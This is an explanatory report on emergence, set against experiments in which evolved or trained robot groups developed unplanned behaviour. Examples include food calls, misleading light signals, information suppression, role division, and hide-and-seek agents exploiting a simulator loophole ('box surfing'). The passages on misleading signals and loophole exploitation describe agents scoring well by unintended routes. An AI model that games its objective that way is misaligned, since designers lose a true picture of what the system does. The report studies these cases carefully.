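# Epistemological and ontological emergence, and the difficulty of predicting what groups of robots evolve to do

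## What emergence means, and how robots come to have behaviour nobody wrote

Emergence occurs when a whole has properties or behaviour that its parts do not have on their own. George Henry Lewes gave the word its philosophical sense in 1875, and for the next fifty years philosophers used it mostly to argue about chemistry and life. Interest revived in the 1970s with the study of complex systems. Today the word is common in robotics, where engineers often no longer write a robot's behaviour by hand. Instead, they set a task and a way of scoring it, and a computer searches for a program that scores well.

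Groups of robots built this way often do things that nobody designed. They may invent a signal or learn to obstruct a rival team, and their builders may find out only by watching. The builders may have failed to predict the behaviour because they had the wrong model or too little computing time, or the behaviour may be something new that nobody could have predicted from any knowledge of the parts. The word "emergent" covers both claims, though they need very different evidence.

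### Parts, wholes and two senses of emergence

A warehouse where forty wheeled robots carry shelves along narrow aisles can be described at two levels. A micro-description lists each robot's position, speed, heading and program state, and the rules by which one robot brakes for another. A macro-description covers the whole system in fewer or different variables, such as robots per metre of aisle or the length of the queue at the packing station. Traffic jams belong to the macro-description. No single robot can be a jam, and a jam can move backwards along an aisle even though every robot in it is standing still or moving forwards.

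However, a whole can easily have a property that its parts cannot have. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, gives the example of a circle, which has a shape although its points have none. Anyone who knows that the points are all the same distance from a centre can work out the shape at once. Most writers therefore require more before they call a property emergent, and they disagree about what.

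A property is epistemologically emergent when it counts as emergent because of what an observer or designer knows, models or can compute. For robots, the observer is the design team, and emergence depends on the designers' model, which includes everything the team uses to anticipate the system, from equations and a simulator to assumptions and plain expectations. The warehouse jam is epistemologically emergent for a team that tested its robots one at a time, but may not be for a team that includes a traffic engineer. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* distinguishes three strengths of this kind of emergence: a property may be unpredictable in practice, for any finite knower, or even for an ideal knower. A faster computer can remove the first kind of unpredictability, but no computer can remove the third.

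A property is ontologically emergent when it is new in the world itself. In the strict sense, nobody could derive it from the parts, their relations and their laws, even with complete knowledge and unlimited computation. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad gave the classic statement of this idea in 1925. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" who knows everything about the parts but still has to wait for the first actual instance of the whole to learn what it will be like. On this view, the archangel cannot predict the whole because nature contains additional laws that link one level of organisation to the next. Broad added that once someone has discovered such a law, it can be used for prediction like any other, so an ontologically emergent property need not stay unpredictable. For the jam to qualify, robots packed into an aisle would have to obey a law that cannot be derived from any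 facts about motors, wheels, programs and floors.

A set of properties A supervenes on a set B when "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supervenience*, 2005). If a warehouse's jams supervene on its robots, shelves and floor tiles, then two warehouses that match in every detail of these must also have the same jams.

Believers in ontological emergence usually accept supervenience too, so it does not distinguish the two senses of emergence. Broad held that the parts completely determine the emergent property, even though it cannot be deduced from them. The dispute is over how strong this "cannot" is, which depends on whether the link between parts and whole is a further law of nature that might have been different, or whether the whole comes automatically once the parts are in place.

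### "Weak" and "strong"

Authors use the labels "weak" and "strong" emergence in incompatible ways. Bedau calls a behaviour weakly emergent when it can be derived from the micro-level facts, but only by simulation. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the low-level principles, and strongly emergent when it cannot be deduced from low-level truths even in principle. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, defines both kinds without reference to what anyone knows. In both, a higher-level feature depends on its base but is distinct from it. A Strongly emergent feature has a power that its base lacks, while a Weakly emergent one is compatible with physicalism, the view that everything is fundamentally physical.

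The same confusion appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Its earlier entry discusses Bedau's definition under epistemological emergence, while the present version of *Emergent Properties* lists it among the weak forms of ontological emergence. In this report, "weak emergence" has Bedau's meaning, except where the term is attributed to Wilson. "Strong emergence" means the strict form of ontological emergence, in which new fundamental powers or laws appear at the level of the whole.

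### How a controller evolves

A controller is the program or neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. A neural network's connection strengths, which are a long list of numbers, determine which readings lead to which movements. An engineer could in principle choose these numbers by hand, but in evolutionary robotics, which began with experiments in the early 1990s, a computer searches for them using a procedure modelled on natural selection.

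*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes how robot controllers evolve. The search starts from a population of random "genomes", each encoding one controller, so the first robots move without coordination. Each controller drives a real or simulated robot, and a fitness function scores how well it does, for instance at moving fast without collisions. The computer keeps the best-scoring genomes, recombines them in pairs, adds random mutations and tests the offspring. The behaviour usually settles after some hundreds of rounds.

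Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, evolved teams of two simulated e-pucks, small wheeled robots common in teaching. The robots had to find a patch of food in an arena one metre square, and their floor sensors could detect the food only when they were on top of it. Both robots in a team ran the same genome of 1,768 numbers. Each generation had 48 genomes. Each genome was tested in six one-minute episodes, and its score was the fraction of that time that the robots spent over the food. The ten best genomes passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 38 were offspring of parents drawn at random from the best 25. The 150 generations took 43,200 episodes, or thirty days of simulated robot time, which one desktop computer ran in about six hours.

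The procedure compares teams' total scores without examining how they earned them, so any behaviour that produces a high score can be selected. It also needs little knowledge of the problem. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) describes the method as treating networks as "black-box controllers".

### How a controller learns from reward

Reinforcement learning achieves a similar result in a different way. In the basic loop described in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, then the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The aim is to make the sum of rewards over an episode as large as possible on average. A robot's controller is its policy, which *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as a mapping from perceived states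 to actions.

Typically the computer runs the current controller with some randomness in its choices, records which actions led to more reward than usual, and adjusts the network's numbers to make those actions more likely. Evolution instead scores whole controllers and copies the better ones. But the reward function does the same job as the fitness function, and in both methods the designers specify what counts as success but not how to achieve it.

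When robots compete, designers often use self-play, in which agents train against copies or past versions of themselves (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). The designers then do not write the opponent's behaviour either. Each improvement in the controller also produces a harder opponent, so the task changes during training.

In *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two teams of robot vehicles in this way. Each team had to build a two-storey structure from blocks and folding ramps, but the arena held one block too few for both to finish. Any reward one team gained, the other lost. The teams were rewarded for building and winning, with no separate reward for obstructing each other, but they developed strategies of attack and defence during training.

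### What designers write and what they leave out

In all these experiments, people specify the robots' bodies, sensors, environment and score, but not their behaviour. In Montes-Gonzalez's study, for example, each robot could emit a one-bit signal, and its partner's sensors registered the signal's arrival, direction and strength. Nothing in the program connected the signal with food, and the score did not reward signalling.

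Three independent runs with identical settings produced teams that scored almost the same, between 0.57 and 0.60, but behaved differently. One team evolved a food call. Its robots signalled during 96% of their time on the food and 1.3% of their time elsewhere. In the second team, the robots never signalled and each searched alone. In the third, they signalled almost continuously away from the food and intermittently on it, which gave the partner a beacon to steer by. To test whether the signals affected performance, Montes-Gonzalez made them arrive from random directions. The score fell from 0.59 to 0.35 for the team with the food call and from 0.60 to 0.20 for the team with the beacon, and barely changed for the silent team.

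Behaviour that nobody wrote still depends on the designers' choices. When Montes-Gonzalez added two inputs that gave each robot the direction and nearness of the food, signalling died out by generation 90. This was a single run, but the reason is clear enough, since the signal no longer gave the receiver any information it lacked.

Behaviour that nobody wrote is not always hard to foresee. An engineer could have guessed the result of one experiment that Floreano and Keller report, in which round robots could drive equally well in either direction but had six distance sensors on one side and two on the other. The fitness function did not include direction, yet in every replicate the best robots drove with the six-sensor side in front, because those that went the other way hit corners more often and left fewer offspring.

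Designers choose how much of a robot's behaviour to leave unwritten. Zhao and colleagues blocked actions they judged useless and supplied small rule-based planners for awkward manoeuvres such as backing into a ramp, which left only the higher-level strategy to be learned. Anyone who claims that a behaviour "was not programmed" therefore needs to list what was programmed.

### Four grades of unpredictability

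"Nobody could have predicted it" may mean any of four things:

1. A behaviour is unforeseen when nobody predicted it. Montes-Gonzalez expected built-in reflexes for exploring and avoiding obstacles to help evolution along. Controllers with the reflexes scored between 0.26 and 0.36 on average, against 0.59 without them. The explanation came afterwards, from ordinary analysis: the reflexes kept interrupting the network's own search, and the avoidance reflex treated the partner as an obstacle.

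2. A behaviour has no shortcut when only running the system shows it. An example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule about their neighbours. To learn how many cells will be on a thousand steps after a random start, one has to work through the thousand steps.

3. A question about behaviour is undecidable when no general method can settle it for every case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Running the program is no substitute, because one that is still going today may stop tomorrow. Many particular programs are easy to judge even so.

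4. A behaviour is irreducible when it is not derivable from the parts even in principle. The only clear case that Chalmers accepts is conscious experience: complete physical knowledge of the brain would not, in his view, allow a colour-blind scientist to deduce what seeing red is like.

Surprise shows only that a behaviour was unforeseen. Chalmers gives the example of the glider, a small pattern in the Game of Life that travels across the grid, although the rule contains nothing about travelling. People who know only the rule do not expect gliders, yet gliders can be calculated from the rule and the starting cells. Bedau's classification leaves out the view that bases emergence on an observer's surprise, and covers only approaches he regards as objective.

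Determinism does not rule out surprise either. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) recalls being taught as a student that computers, as deterministic machines, could never do something new, and then seeing behaviour in game programs "that appeared not to have been programmed into them". The programs had one component that searched through possible moves and another that evaluated positions. Although the moves were new to the people watching, they all followed from the code.

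Each of the other grades needs its own evidence. Montes-Gonzalez learned which signalling habit a run would produce by carrying out the run, which fits equally well with there being no shortcut and with nobody having looked for one. Even a failed forecast can be hard to establish. Montes-Gonzalez also expected a larger arena to make signalling more common, but two of the three runs in each arena produced a useful signal. With so few runs, a real increase could easily have gone unnoticed.

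## Experiments in which groups of robots evolved or learned unplanned behaviour

An older experiment on robots that signal with light had twenty runs for each set of conditions, far more than Montes-Gonzalez's three. That is enough to distinguish the results that the conditions determined from those that varied between otherwise identical runs.

### Signals that help and signals that mislead

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena three metres square, with a food source near one corner and a poison source near the opposite one. Both glowed red, so a robot could see them from anywhere but could not tell them apart until it drove onto the paper disc underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. In each one-minute trial, a robot gained a point for every twentieth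 of a second it spent on the food and lost a point for every twentieth it spent on the poison. Each robot also had a ring of blue lights, which it could switch on without penalty, and a camera that registered red and blue in four directions. Its controller had ten inputs wired directly to three outputs, two for the tracks and one for the light, so thirty numbers determined its behaviour.

Only eight robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed one another away. A robot that lit up at the food therefore helped the others to find it but risked its own place. Whether such a signal evolves should depend on who benefits, so Floreano and colleagues varied how related the robots were and whether selection acted on individuals or colonies. In related colonies all ten robots had the same genome, while unrelated colonies were random mixtures. Under individual selection, the best 20% of all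 1,000 robots became the parents of the next generation. Under colony selection, any robot in the best 20 of the 100 colonies could be a parent. Each of the four combinations ran twenty times, for 500 generations, from random genomes. Control runs with the blue lights disabled showed how well the robots did without signals. To compare the conditions, the researchers averaged the performance of all 100 colonies over the last 50 generations of each run.

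Working lights raised performance in three of the four combinations. With related robots and selection on colonies, 12 of the 20 runs produced robots that lit up near the food and drove towards blue light. In the other eight runs the robots lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they steered away from blue light. Both strategies worked, but robots that signalled food scored about a third higher, averaging 259.6 (standard deviation 29.5) against 197.0 (standard deviation 16.8). Floreano and colleagues suggest that signalling food worked better because a robot can keep signalling for as long as it feeds, and its light stays visible when the crowd around the food hides the red glow.

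Populations with the poorer code kept it. None of these twenty runs switched codes in the last 200 generations, because a robot that signals or responds differently from the rest loses the benefit of the existing code before a new one can form. Switching was easier where poison signalling was weaker. In the other two combinations that benefited from signalling, robots with the poison code lit up only 18% and 24% of the time when they detected poison, compared with 82% in the first combination. Four of those runs switched to the food signal late on.

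In the fourth combination, with unrelated robots and selection on individuals, colonies with working lights did worse than colonies without them. In all twenty runs the robots tended to light up far from the food, but in 17 of them they also tended to drive towards blue light, so the signal drew rivals away from the food. The researchers call this strategy deceptive. The word describes the light's effect on other robots, since a network of thirty connections is too small to form a plan to deceive.

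The researchers had theoretical reasons to expect part of this. Biologists expect costly cooperation mainly among relatives or where whole groups compete, and the helpful signals appeared under those conditions. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) describes a counterpart to *kin selection*, the process by which individuals favour their relatives, in which robots can reduce their own chances of survival by helping robots with which they share information.

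The robots' attraction to the misleading light was unexpected, because selection ought to favour robots that avoid blue light if it marks places without food. Floreano and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In the early generations, robots still flashed at random, but those that had found the food stayed there, so more blue light came from that area and robots that drove towards blue found food sooner. Once this response was common, a robot could gain by lighting up away from the food. A separate experiment supports the first step, because robots forced to flash at random evolved to approach blue light. The response also weakened significantly over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if selection had begun to remove it.

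The misleading signals were therefore unforeseen, but sensors, crowding and selection are enough to explain them. The choice between the food code and the poison code is harder to forecast, because runs that differed only in their random numbers split 12 to 8. As with Montes-Gonzalez's runs, this fits the second grade, in which there is no shortcut to the outcome, but does not establish it, because the first fifty generations might already contain a reliable sign of which code will evolve.

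Mitri, Floreano and Keller later returned to the unrelated robots and followed them generation by generation in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (2009). Each group again had ten robots, and the experiment used 100 groups, 500 generations and twenty runs. This time the researchers predicted that selection would favour robots that concealed the food's location, because the robots competed for places at the food.

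To test this they needed a measure of how much the lights gave away. At each moment they ranked the four quadrants of a robot's view from most to least blue, and recorded how often the food lay in the quadrant of each rank. If these four shares are p1 to p4, the uncertainty about the food's direction is the Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log p. It reaches its maximum, log 4 or about 1.39, when all four shares are 25% and the lights reveal nothing. The information index is the proportion of this uncertainty that the lights remove:

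I = (1.39 − H) / 1.39

In the first experiment, the robots' lights came on at random half of the time. As the robots got better at finding food and staying there, the index rose, and from about the tenth generation they moved towards blue light. In the second experiment, how the robots used their lights could also evolve. The index peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. If the other three quadrants are equally likely, an index of 0.12 means that the food lies in the bluest quadrant 52% of the time, which makes the light a useful clue for finding food. The index then fell steeply until generation 46, and after generation 52 the robots were consistently less likely to light up near food than near poison.

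So the forecast was right about the direction of the change. However, the researchers found it "somewhat surprising" that the information never fell to zero. At generation 500 the robots still had a weak tendency to approach blue light. On a scale from −1 for always moving away to 1 for always approaching, their response averaged 0.06, compared with 0.2 in the experiment with random lights. Robots also differed greatly in how often they lit up near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never did, while 11.2% did more than half of the time.

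Mitri and colleagues explain the remaining information in the lights by a feedback. As the lights become less informative, robots respond to them less, so a robot that lights up at the food attracts fewer rivals and is at less of a disadvantage. Selection against such robots weakens until mutation produces them as fast as selection removes them. The direct evidence is modest. Selection against lighting up near food was stronger when robots responded more to light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. In another test, the researchers cut the rates of mutation and recombination a hundredfold from generation 250. The robots then lit up near food a third less often, as the explanation implies, but the amount of information in the lights stayed the same because the robots also foraged better and more of them stood at the food.

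The remainder was unforeseen, but a theorist could have predicted it before the experiment, because a balance between mutation and selection is standard population genetics.

### Identical robots with different roles

Signals briefly divide robots into senders and receivers, but some tasks need a lasting division of labour. Quinn, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Evolving controllers for a homogeneous system of physical robots*, evolved such a division among three real robots with identical bodies and controllers. They believed this was the first published case of evolved, coordinated cooperation on physical robots.

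The robots had to move as a group. They started in random positions and had three minutes to move the group's centre one metre without colliding or losing one another. Each robot was about 17 centimetres wide and could use only four infrared sensors, two in front and two behind. Each sensor emits a beam and measures the light that returns. It can detect another robot's body up to about 18 centimetres away and another robot's beam up to about 30 centimetres away, but the same reading could come from a body or a beam, or from one robot or two. The controllers could not use a radio link between robots, a compass or a camera.

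A team's score for a trial was

P × Σ f × (1 − tanh(s/20))

where the sum runs over the time steps. Here f is the distance by which the group's centre has just beaten its previous best, and s is how far the most wayward robot has strayed beyond sensor range. P falls from 1 towards 0.5 as collisions mount up. The formula rewards distance and cohesion, and leaves formation and leadership open.

Quinn and colleagues thought the robots would inevitably have to take different roles, such as a leader and two followers. They did not know how identical robots with poor sensors could settle who did what, so they let evolution set the size and wiring of the neural network as well as its connection strengths.

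The best team travels in single file. The lead robot drives backwards, facing the middle one, and all three swing from side to side. They move at about one centimetre per second, although a robot alone can reach six. The team succeeded in all 100 consecutive trials on the real robots, starting from random positions.

To test whether the robots had different roles, the researchers interfered with the formation. When they removed the rear robot, the other two kept their relative positions but stopped travelling until it returned. When they removed the front robot, the middle one turned round and paired up with the rear one. When they picked up the middle robot and rotated it by 180 degrees, the whole team moved off in the opposite direction, with the front and rear robots swapping roles. A robot's role therefore depends on its place in the line, and the controller can maintain it without any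 long-lasting internal state.

The roles arise from the same rules. A robot drives in a small clockwise circle when it senses nothing, turns towards anything in front of it, and circles more tightly when only its rear sensors respond. Eventually two robots meet face to face and hold each other in place, because each keeps turning towards the other. The beams from the back of one of them attract the third robot, which comes up behind it. The third robot becomes the rear robot, the one it approached becomes the middle robot, and the remaining one leads in reverse. The third robot's arrival also disturbs the pair just enough to start the group moving.

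The researchers then noticed that the team stopped at walls, so they evolved it further in a walled arena. After about 700 generations, the middle robot could break away from the leader at a wall, usually after 20 seconds to a minute, and turn to face the robot behind it. The team then left in the other direction, with the front and rear robots' roles swapped. This reversal could be faster, but only the leader meets the wall, and only with its rear sensors. A U-turn would have brought all three robots up against the wall, and their sensors can hardly tell a wall from a robot.

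Here the designers foresaw the division into roles but not the mechanism. *Evolving controllers for a homogeneous system of physical robots* explains that the mechanism is hard to work out by hand because one robot's movement changes what a second one senses, the second one's response changes what the first one senses, and all three robots act at once. Once the controllers had evolved, however, the simulator showed the designers the mechanism and correctly predicted that the physical robots would use it. The designers had made the simulator deliberately crude and varied its settings from trial to trial, so that only controllers able to cope with a wide range of conditions would score well. All six teams that they transferred to physical robots used the same strategy as in simulation, although the three with the lowest scores performed noticeably worse.

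### Teams that learn by competing

The results of evolution and reinforcement learning are harder for designers to predict when the opponent is learning too. In the 1990s, researchers evolved predator and prey robots against each other. In the best-known later case, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019).

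The hiders received a reward of +1 when all of them were hidden and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The arena contained walls, boxes and ramps, and agents could grab the movable objects or lock them in place. At the start of each game the seekers could not move, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The designers also penalised agents for leaving the play area, but gave no reward for touching an object.

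Over hundreds of millions of games, or episodes, six strategies appeared in turn:

1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders pushed boxes together and locked them to make a shelter.
3. After about 100 million, the seekers moved ramps up to the shelter and climbed in.
4. After about 110 million, the hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area beforehand and locked them there.
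5. After about 380 million, the seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter. The researchers called this box surfing.
6. In response, the hiders locked every box before they built.

Baker and colleagues had thought that the fourth strategy, ramp defence, would be the last. Baker told Quanta Magazine that they "were not expecting" box surfing, and OpenAI wrote that the agents had found strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

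Box surfing works because the simulator lets an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it is standing on the floor, so an agent that stands on a box and holds on to it can carry the box along. The designers had written this movement rule themselves. Although box surfing was unforeseen, anyone who had asked what happens when an agent grabs the box under its feet could have derived the answer from the program without running any training. Other researchers have collected many such simulator loopholes.

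Whether and when training would find the trick is a separate question. In one measurement with the standard settings, agents needed 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp defence, more than the 110 million in the sequence above. The amount of experience used for each update of the network also made a large difference. With the two smallest amounts tested, the agents never reached ramp defence in the episodes allowed. Nobody has offered a way to calculate the order and timing of the strategies from the rules of the game, so these are better candidates for the second grade than box surfing itself.

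The researchers also had trouble measuring progress. In a contest, a steady reward may mean that both teams have stopped improving or that they are improving equally fast. Measurements of how far objects moved were also ambiguous. The researchers therefore relied partly on watching the games and partly on separate skill tests. Agents trained on hide-and-seek did better than untrained ones on many of these tests, but they did not learn drastically faster or finish much better, so their skill with boxes was tied closely to the game. Other agents, which were rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states, moved objects about without any evident purpose and built no shelters. This suggests that the shelters resulted from competition and not merely from having movable boxes.

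Competition now leads physical robots to strategies that nobody programmed. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained drones to race one another, with a sparse reward for winning. The drones learned to fly at the limits of their hardware and to overtake and block opponents, and the researchers tested them in simulation and the real world. The competitively trained drones outperformed those trained the usual way, alone and with a reward for progress along the racing line, especially on courses with obstacles. They also coped to some degree with opponents they had not met in training.

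Overtaking and blocking were not programmed, but they could be foreseen, because human racing drivers do both and a reward for winning makes both worthwhile. The same is true of the attack and defence of Zhao and colleagues' robot vehicles. The strategies that appeared in hide-and-seek in 2019 had surprised its designers. Pasumarti and colleagues, who place their work in the same tradition of competitive games in simulation, later chose competition because it had produced complex strategies there.

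Drones trained in competition transferred from simulation to the real world more reliably than drones trained alone, although both groups used the same simulator, the same random variation in its settings and the same hardware. This is surprising because competition encourages a drone to push the simulated physics to its limits, which might be expected to widen the reality gap, the difference between how a controller performs in simulation and on physical robots.

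### A score without a task

A reward for winning specifies a goal, but even a simple goal can have an unintended solution. *The Predicting Swarm* (Kaiser, 2022) gives the example of a robot that earns a point for every moment in which it does not hit an obstacle. Evolution will most likely produce a robot that stands still, which an engineer can easily foresee by reading the scoring rule carefully. Kaiser's own experiments go further and leave the task out of the scoring rule.

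Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, gave every member of a swarm two neural networks, one to choose its actions and one to predict what its sensors would read at the next step. The score is the average accuracy of the predictions:

F = (1/TNR) × Σ (1 − |p − s|)

Here p is a predicted sensor reading, s is the actual reading, and the sum runs over T time steps, N robots and R sensors per robot. A perfect score is 1. The action network receives no direct reward. It survives if its actions happen to produce sensor readings that the prediction network paired with it can predict.

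The main experiments took place on a square grid whose opposite edges join up. One hundred simulated agents each had 14 sensors, which detected whether nearby cells were occupied. At each step an agent could turn by 90 degrees or move forward one cell, unless another agent was in the way. Kaiser and Hamann varied the side of the grid from 11 to 30 cells, so the agents filled from 83% down to 11% of it. For each of the 20 grid sizes, they ran 50 evolutionary runs of 100 generations.

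The agents arranged themselves into patterns, which the researchers sorted into nine types, including lines, pairs, clusters, pinwheels of four and evenly spaced lattices. All nine types make the agents' surroundings monotonous. In a line, for instance, the agents at the ends face inwards and every agent blocks the next, so none can move and their sensor readings stay constant. The median score of the best controllers ranged from 0.71 on the 15-cell grid to 0.93 on the 29-cell grid.

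The outcome of a single run was uncertain, especially at medium density. On the 16-cell grid, 50 runs produced seven of the nine patterns. The distribution of patterns across runs was much more regular. Grouping dominated the crowded grids, where agents had no room to do anything else, and pairs, lines and scattered agents became more common as space increased. On the 15-cell grid, 72% of runs ended in groups and 20% in lines. Apart from dispersal, the most common structures on the 20-cell grid were pairs (27%) and lines (25%).

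Kaiser and Hamann also steered the result by fixing four of the 14 predictions in advance, so that each agent always predicted that the two cells in front of it and the two behind it would be occupied. Lines then appeared in 36% of runs on the 15-cell grid and 90% on the 20-cell grid. When they fixed all 14 predictions to match a line, every run on both grids produced lines, which was unsurprising because the score now specified that pattern.

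For comparison with the evolved controllers, the researchers generated 5,000 random controllers, kept the one with the most accurate predictions, and repeated this 50 times for each grid size. The mix of patterns differed significantly from the evolved mix on only two of the 20 grids, although with 50 cases per group the test would miss moderate differences. Evolution did make lines, pairs and squares more likely overall, but much of the variety seems to come from the crowding and the score. Improvement over generations mattered more for accuracy, since evolved controllers predicted better than the selected random ones on every grid.

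In the runs with real robots, four small wheeled robots drove around an arena scattered with light wooden cubes and evolved their controllers on board for about 65 minutes per run. A connection failure spoiled one of the five runs. In three of the other four, the robots ended up driving in circles, and in the remaining one they drove backwards. Both behaviours had already appeared in simulation. The circling robots had cleared the cubes out of their way early in the run, after which their sensors detected little that was new.

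Critics of the general idea had anticipated something like this with their "dark-room problem", which is that the easiest way to avoid surprise is to find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. Kaiser and Hamann reply that in a swarm the other robots are part of each robot's surroundings, which can lead to more active behaviour. The grid patterns give this some support, but the physical robots, circling in the space they had cleared, behaved more as the critics described. Nobody foresaw the exact pattern in a single run on the grid, although anyone who thought about the score could have predicted the effect of crowding and the tendency towards monotony.

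### How common such surprises are

These experiments cannot show how often groups of robots surprise their designers, because researchers write up what is interesting, and editors and journalists then select from those reports. Lehman and colleagues call their 2018 compilation of cases from digital evolution, which Baker and colleagues cite, a "collection of anecdotes". Such a collection can show that surprises happen in many different systems, but it does not count the experiments that went as planned.

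A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 20 of 1,000 experiments surprise their designers. If half of those 20 reach a wide readership, but only one in twenty of the other 980 does, readers will hear of 10 surprising experiments and 49 ordinary ones. They will conclude that about 17% of experiments surprise their designers, when the true figure is 2%.

Researchers also select among results within a single study. Quinn and colleagues began ten evolutionary runs and stopped four early because they looked unpromising. The other six produced teams that behaved significantly differently, and the researchers analysed only the best one in detail. This was sensible for showing that evolved teamwork is possible, and they reported it openly. But the snake-like formation is one outcome from ten attempts, and a reader who knows only that formation cannot tell whether the other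 teams were more or less predictable.

Kaiser and Hamann helpfully provide full counts for all 50 runs on every grid size. But they defined their nine patterns after a first look at the results, so the counts show how often each pattern occurred, not how often anyone would have predicted it. To measure that, designers would have to write down their forecasts before the runs. Otherwise they have to rely on their memory of what they expected, and an outcome that already has a good explanation can easily seem either obvious or astonishing.

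Unplanned behaviour may also be under-reported. Kaiser notes that a fitness function often needs extensive refinement before it stops producing unwanted behaviour. Each discarded version may have surprised somebody, but few are likely to be published. Some unplanned behaviour probably also goes unnoticed because the robots score well and nobody looks closely at how they do it.

The experiment on concealed food comes closest to a fair test of prediction. Mitri and colleagues had an expectation based on theory and reported results from all twenty runs. They were right about the direction of change but wrong about where it would stop.

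## Behaviour that falls outside the designers' model

Mitri and colleagues learned that their theory was partly wrong by comparing their forecast with the robots' behaviour. Under one definition of emergence, which relies on the same comparison, a behaviour is emergent when it departs from an observer's model of the system and the observer needs a new model to predict it.

The account comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and from Peter Cariani, who applied it to robots and brains. In *Anticipatory Systems*, written in 1979, Rosen (2012) studied systems that contain a model of themselves or their surroundings and act on its predictions, so he had to work out what makes one thing a model of another. Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997), in *Detection and emergence*, call the view Rosen and Cariani share "emergence-relative-to-a-model".

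### Prediction, departure and repair

Cariani (2001), in *Symbols and dynamics in the brain*, takes the basic modelling procedure from the physicist Heinrich Hertz, who described it in 1894. An observer measures something and uses the reading as the starting value of a calculation that gives a predicted reading for a second measurement. The observer then makes the second measurement and compares the reading with the prediction. A model of this kind consists of a list of quantities to measure, called observables, and rules for calculating some of them from others.

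Bonabeau and Dessalles divide emergence into three periods. At first the observer's model predicts the system's behaviour correctly. Then the behaviour departs from the prediction. Finally the observer finds a new model that works, either by relating the existing observables in a new way or by adding another.

The warehouse robots can illustrate both repairs. Suppose the designers model an aisle with one rule, which gives the robots' speed from the number of robots per metre. At 0.2 robots per metre the rule gives 1.5 metres per second, so 18 robots a minute should pass the end of the aisle. For a month, a counter there records that rate. Then on some days it records only 12 a minute, which means the robots are moving at 1 metre per second.

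The designers may find that on slow days the next aisle is crowded and robots have to wait at the junction. If they were already counting the robots in that aisle, they need only a new rule that connects two quantities they already have. But if all their counts are the same on slow and fast days, no rule based on those counts can tell the days apart, because a rule gives the same answer whenever it has the same inputs. Unless the slowdowns are random, the designers then have to measure something else. They might discover that the robots' wheels were slipping on slow days because the cleaners had washed the floor.

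Bonabeau and Dessalles count both repairs as emergence. Cariani calls the first *combinatoric* emergence and the second *creative* emergence, and treats only the second as the appearance of something fundamentally new. Cariani (1997), in *L’émergence de nouveaux signaux primitifs dans les systèmes neuronaux*, compares the first to new words spelled with a fixed alphabet and the second to a new letter. They differ in what the observer has to do to predict the system again. Each independent observable adds one dimension to the model, so the wetness of the floor raises the number of dimensions by one, while the rule about the junction leaves it unchanged.

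A system can have an enormous number of possible behaviours and still be only combinatoric. Bird, Layzell and colleagues (2003), in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, give the example of the Khepera, a small research robot with sixteen infrared and light sensors. Each sensor can take 1,024 values, which gives 2^160 combinations of readings. No experiment could try them all, but the designers fixed the full set when they chose the sensors. A learning controller can connect these readings to wheel speeds in unexpected ways, but it cannot add to the set.

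By this standard, the food calls and single-file teams of the earlier experiments were combinatoric. They surprised or impressed their designers, who could still describe them completely in terms of the lights, sensors and movements they had provided. Bird and colleagues use evidence from electronics to argue that new elements can appear only if some aspects of a system are outside the designer's control.

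### Circuits that used unlisted physics

Engineers usually design a circuit from parts with known functions. They consider a resistor's resistance, for example, and ignore most of the physics inside it. In hardware evolution, a computer instead sets up each candidate circuit on a real device and scores its output. Any physical effect that raises the score can then spread through the population, even if no engineer would have thought to use it.

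Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, published the best-known example in 1996. He wanted a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a high voltage for one and a low one for the other. The circuits ran in a ten-by-ten corner of the cells on a reconfigurable chip. Each genome's 1,800 bits determined what every cell did and which neighbours it connected to. A circuit's score depended on the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.

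Thompson gave the circuit no clock. Signals pass through a cell in a few billionths of a second, tens of thousands of times faster than either tone repeats, so a conventional designer would have needed some way to measure longer intervals. Yet after several thousand generations, the best circuit distinguished the tones almost perfectly.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held the outputs of individual cells at a fixed value and checked whether the circuit still worked. Doing this to most of the cells had no effect. The circuit performed worse when he did it to the others, even though a few of them had no wired path to the output and so, according to the circuit diagram, could not influence it. Thompson suggested that these few might act on their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, and left open which it was.

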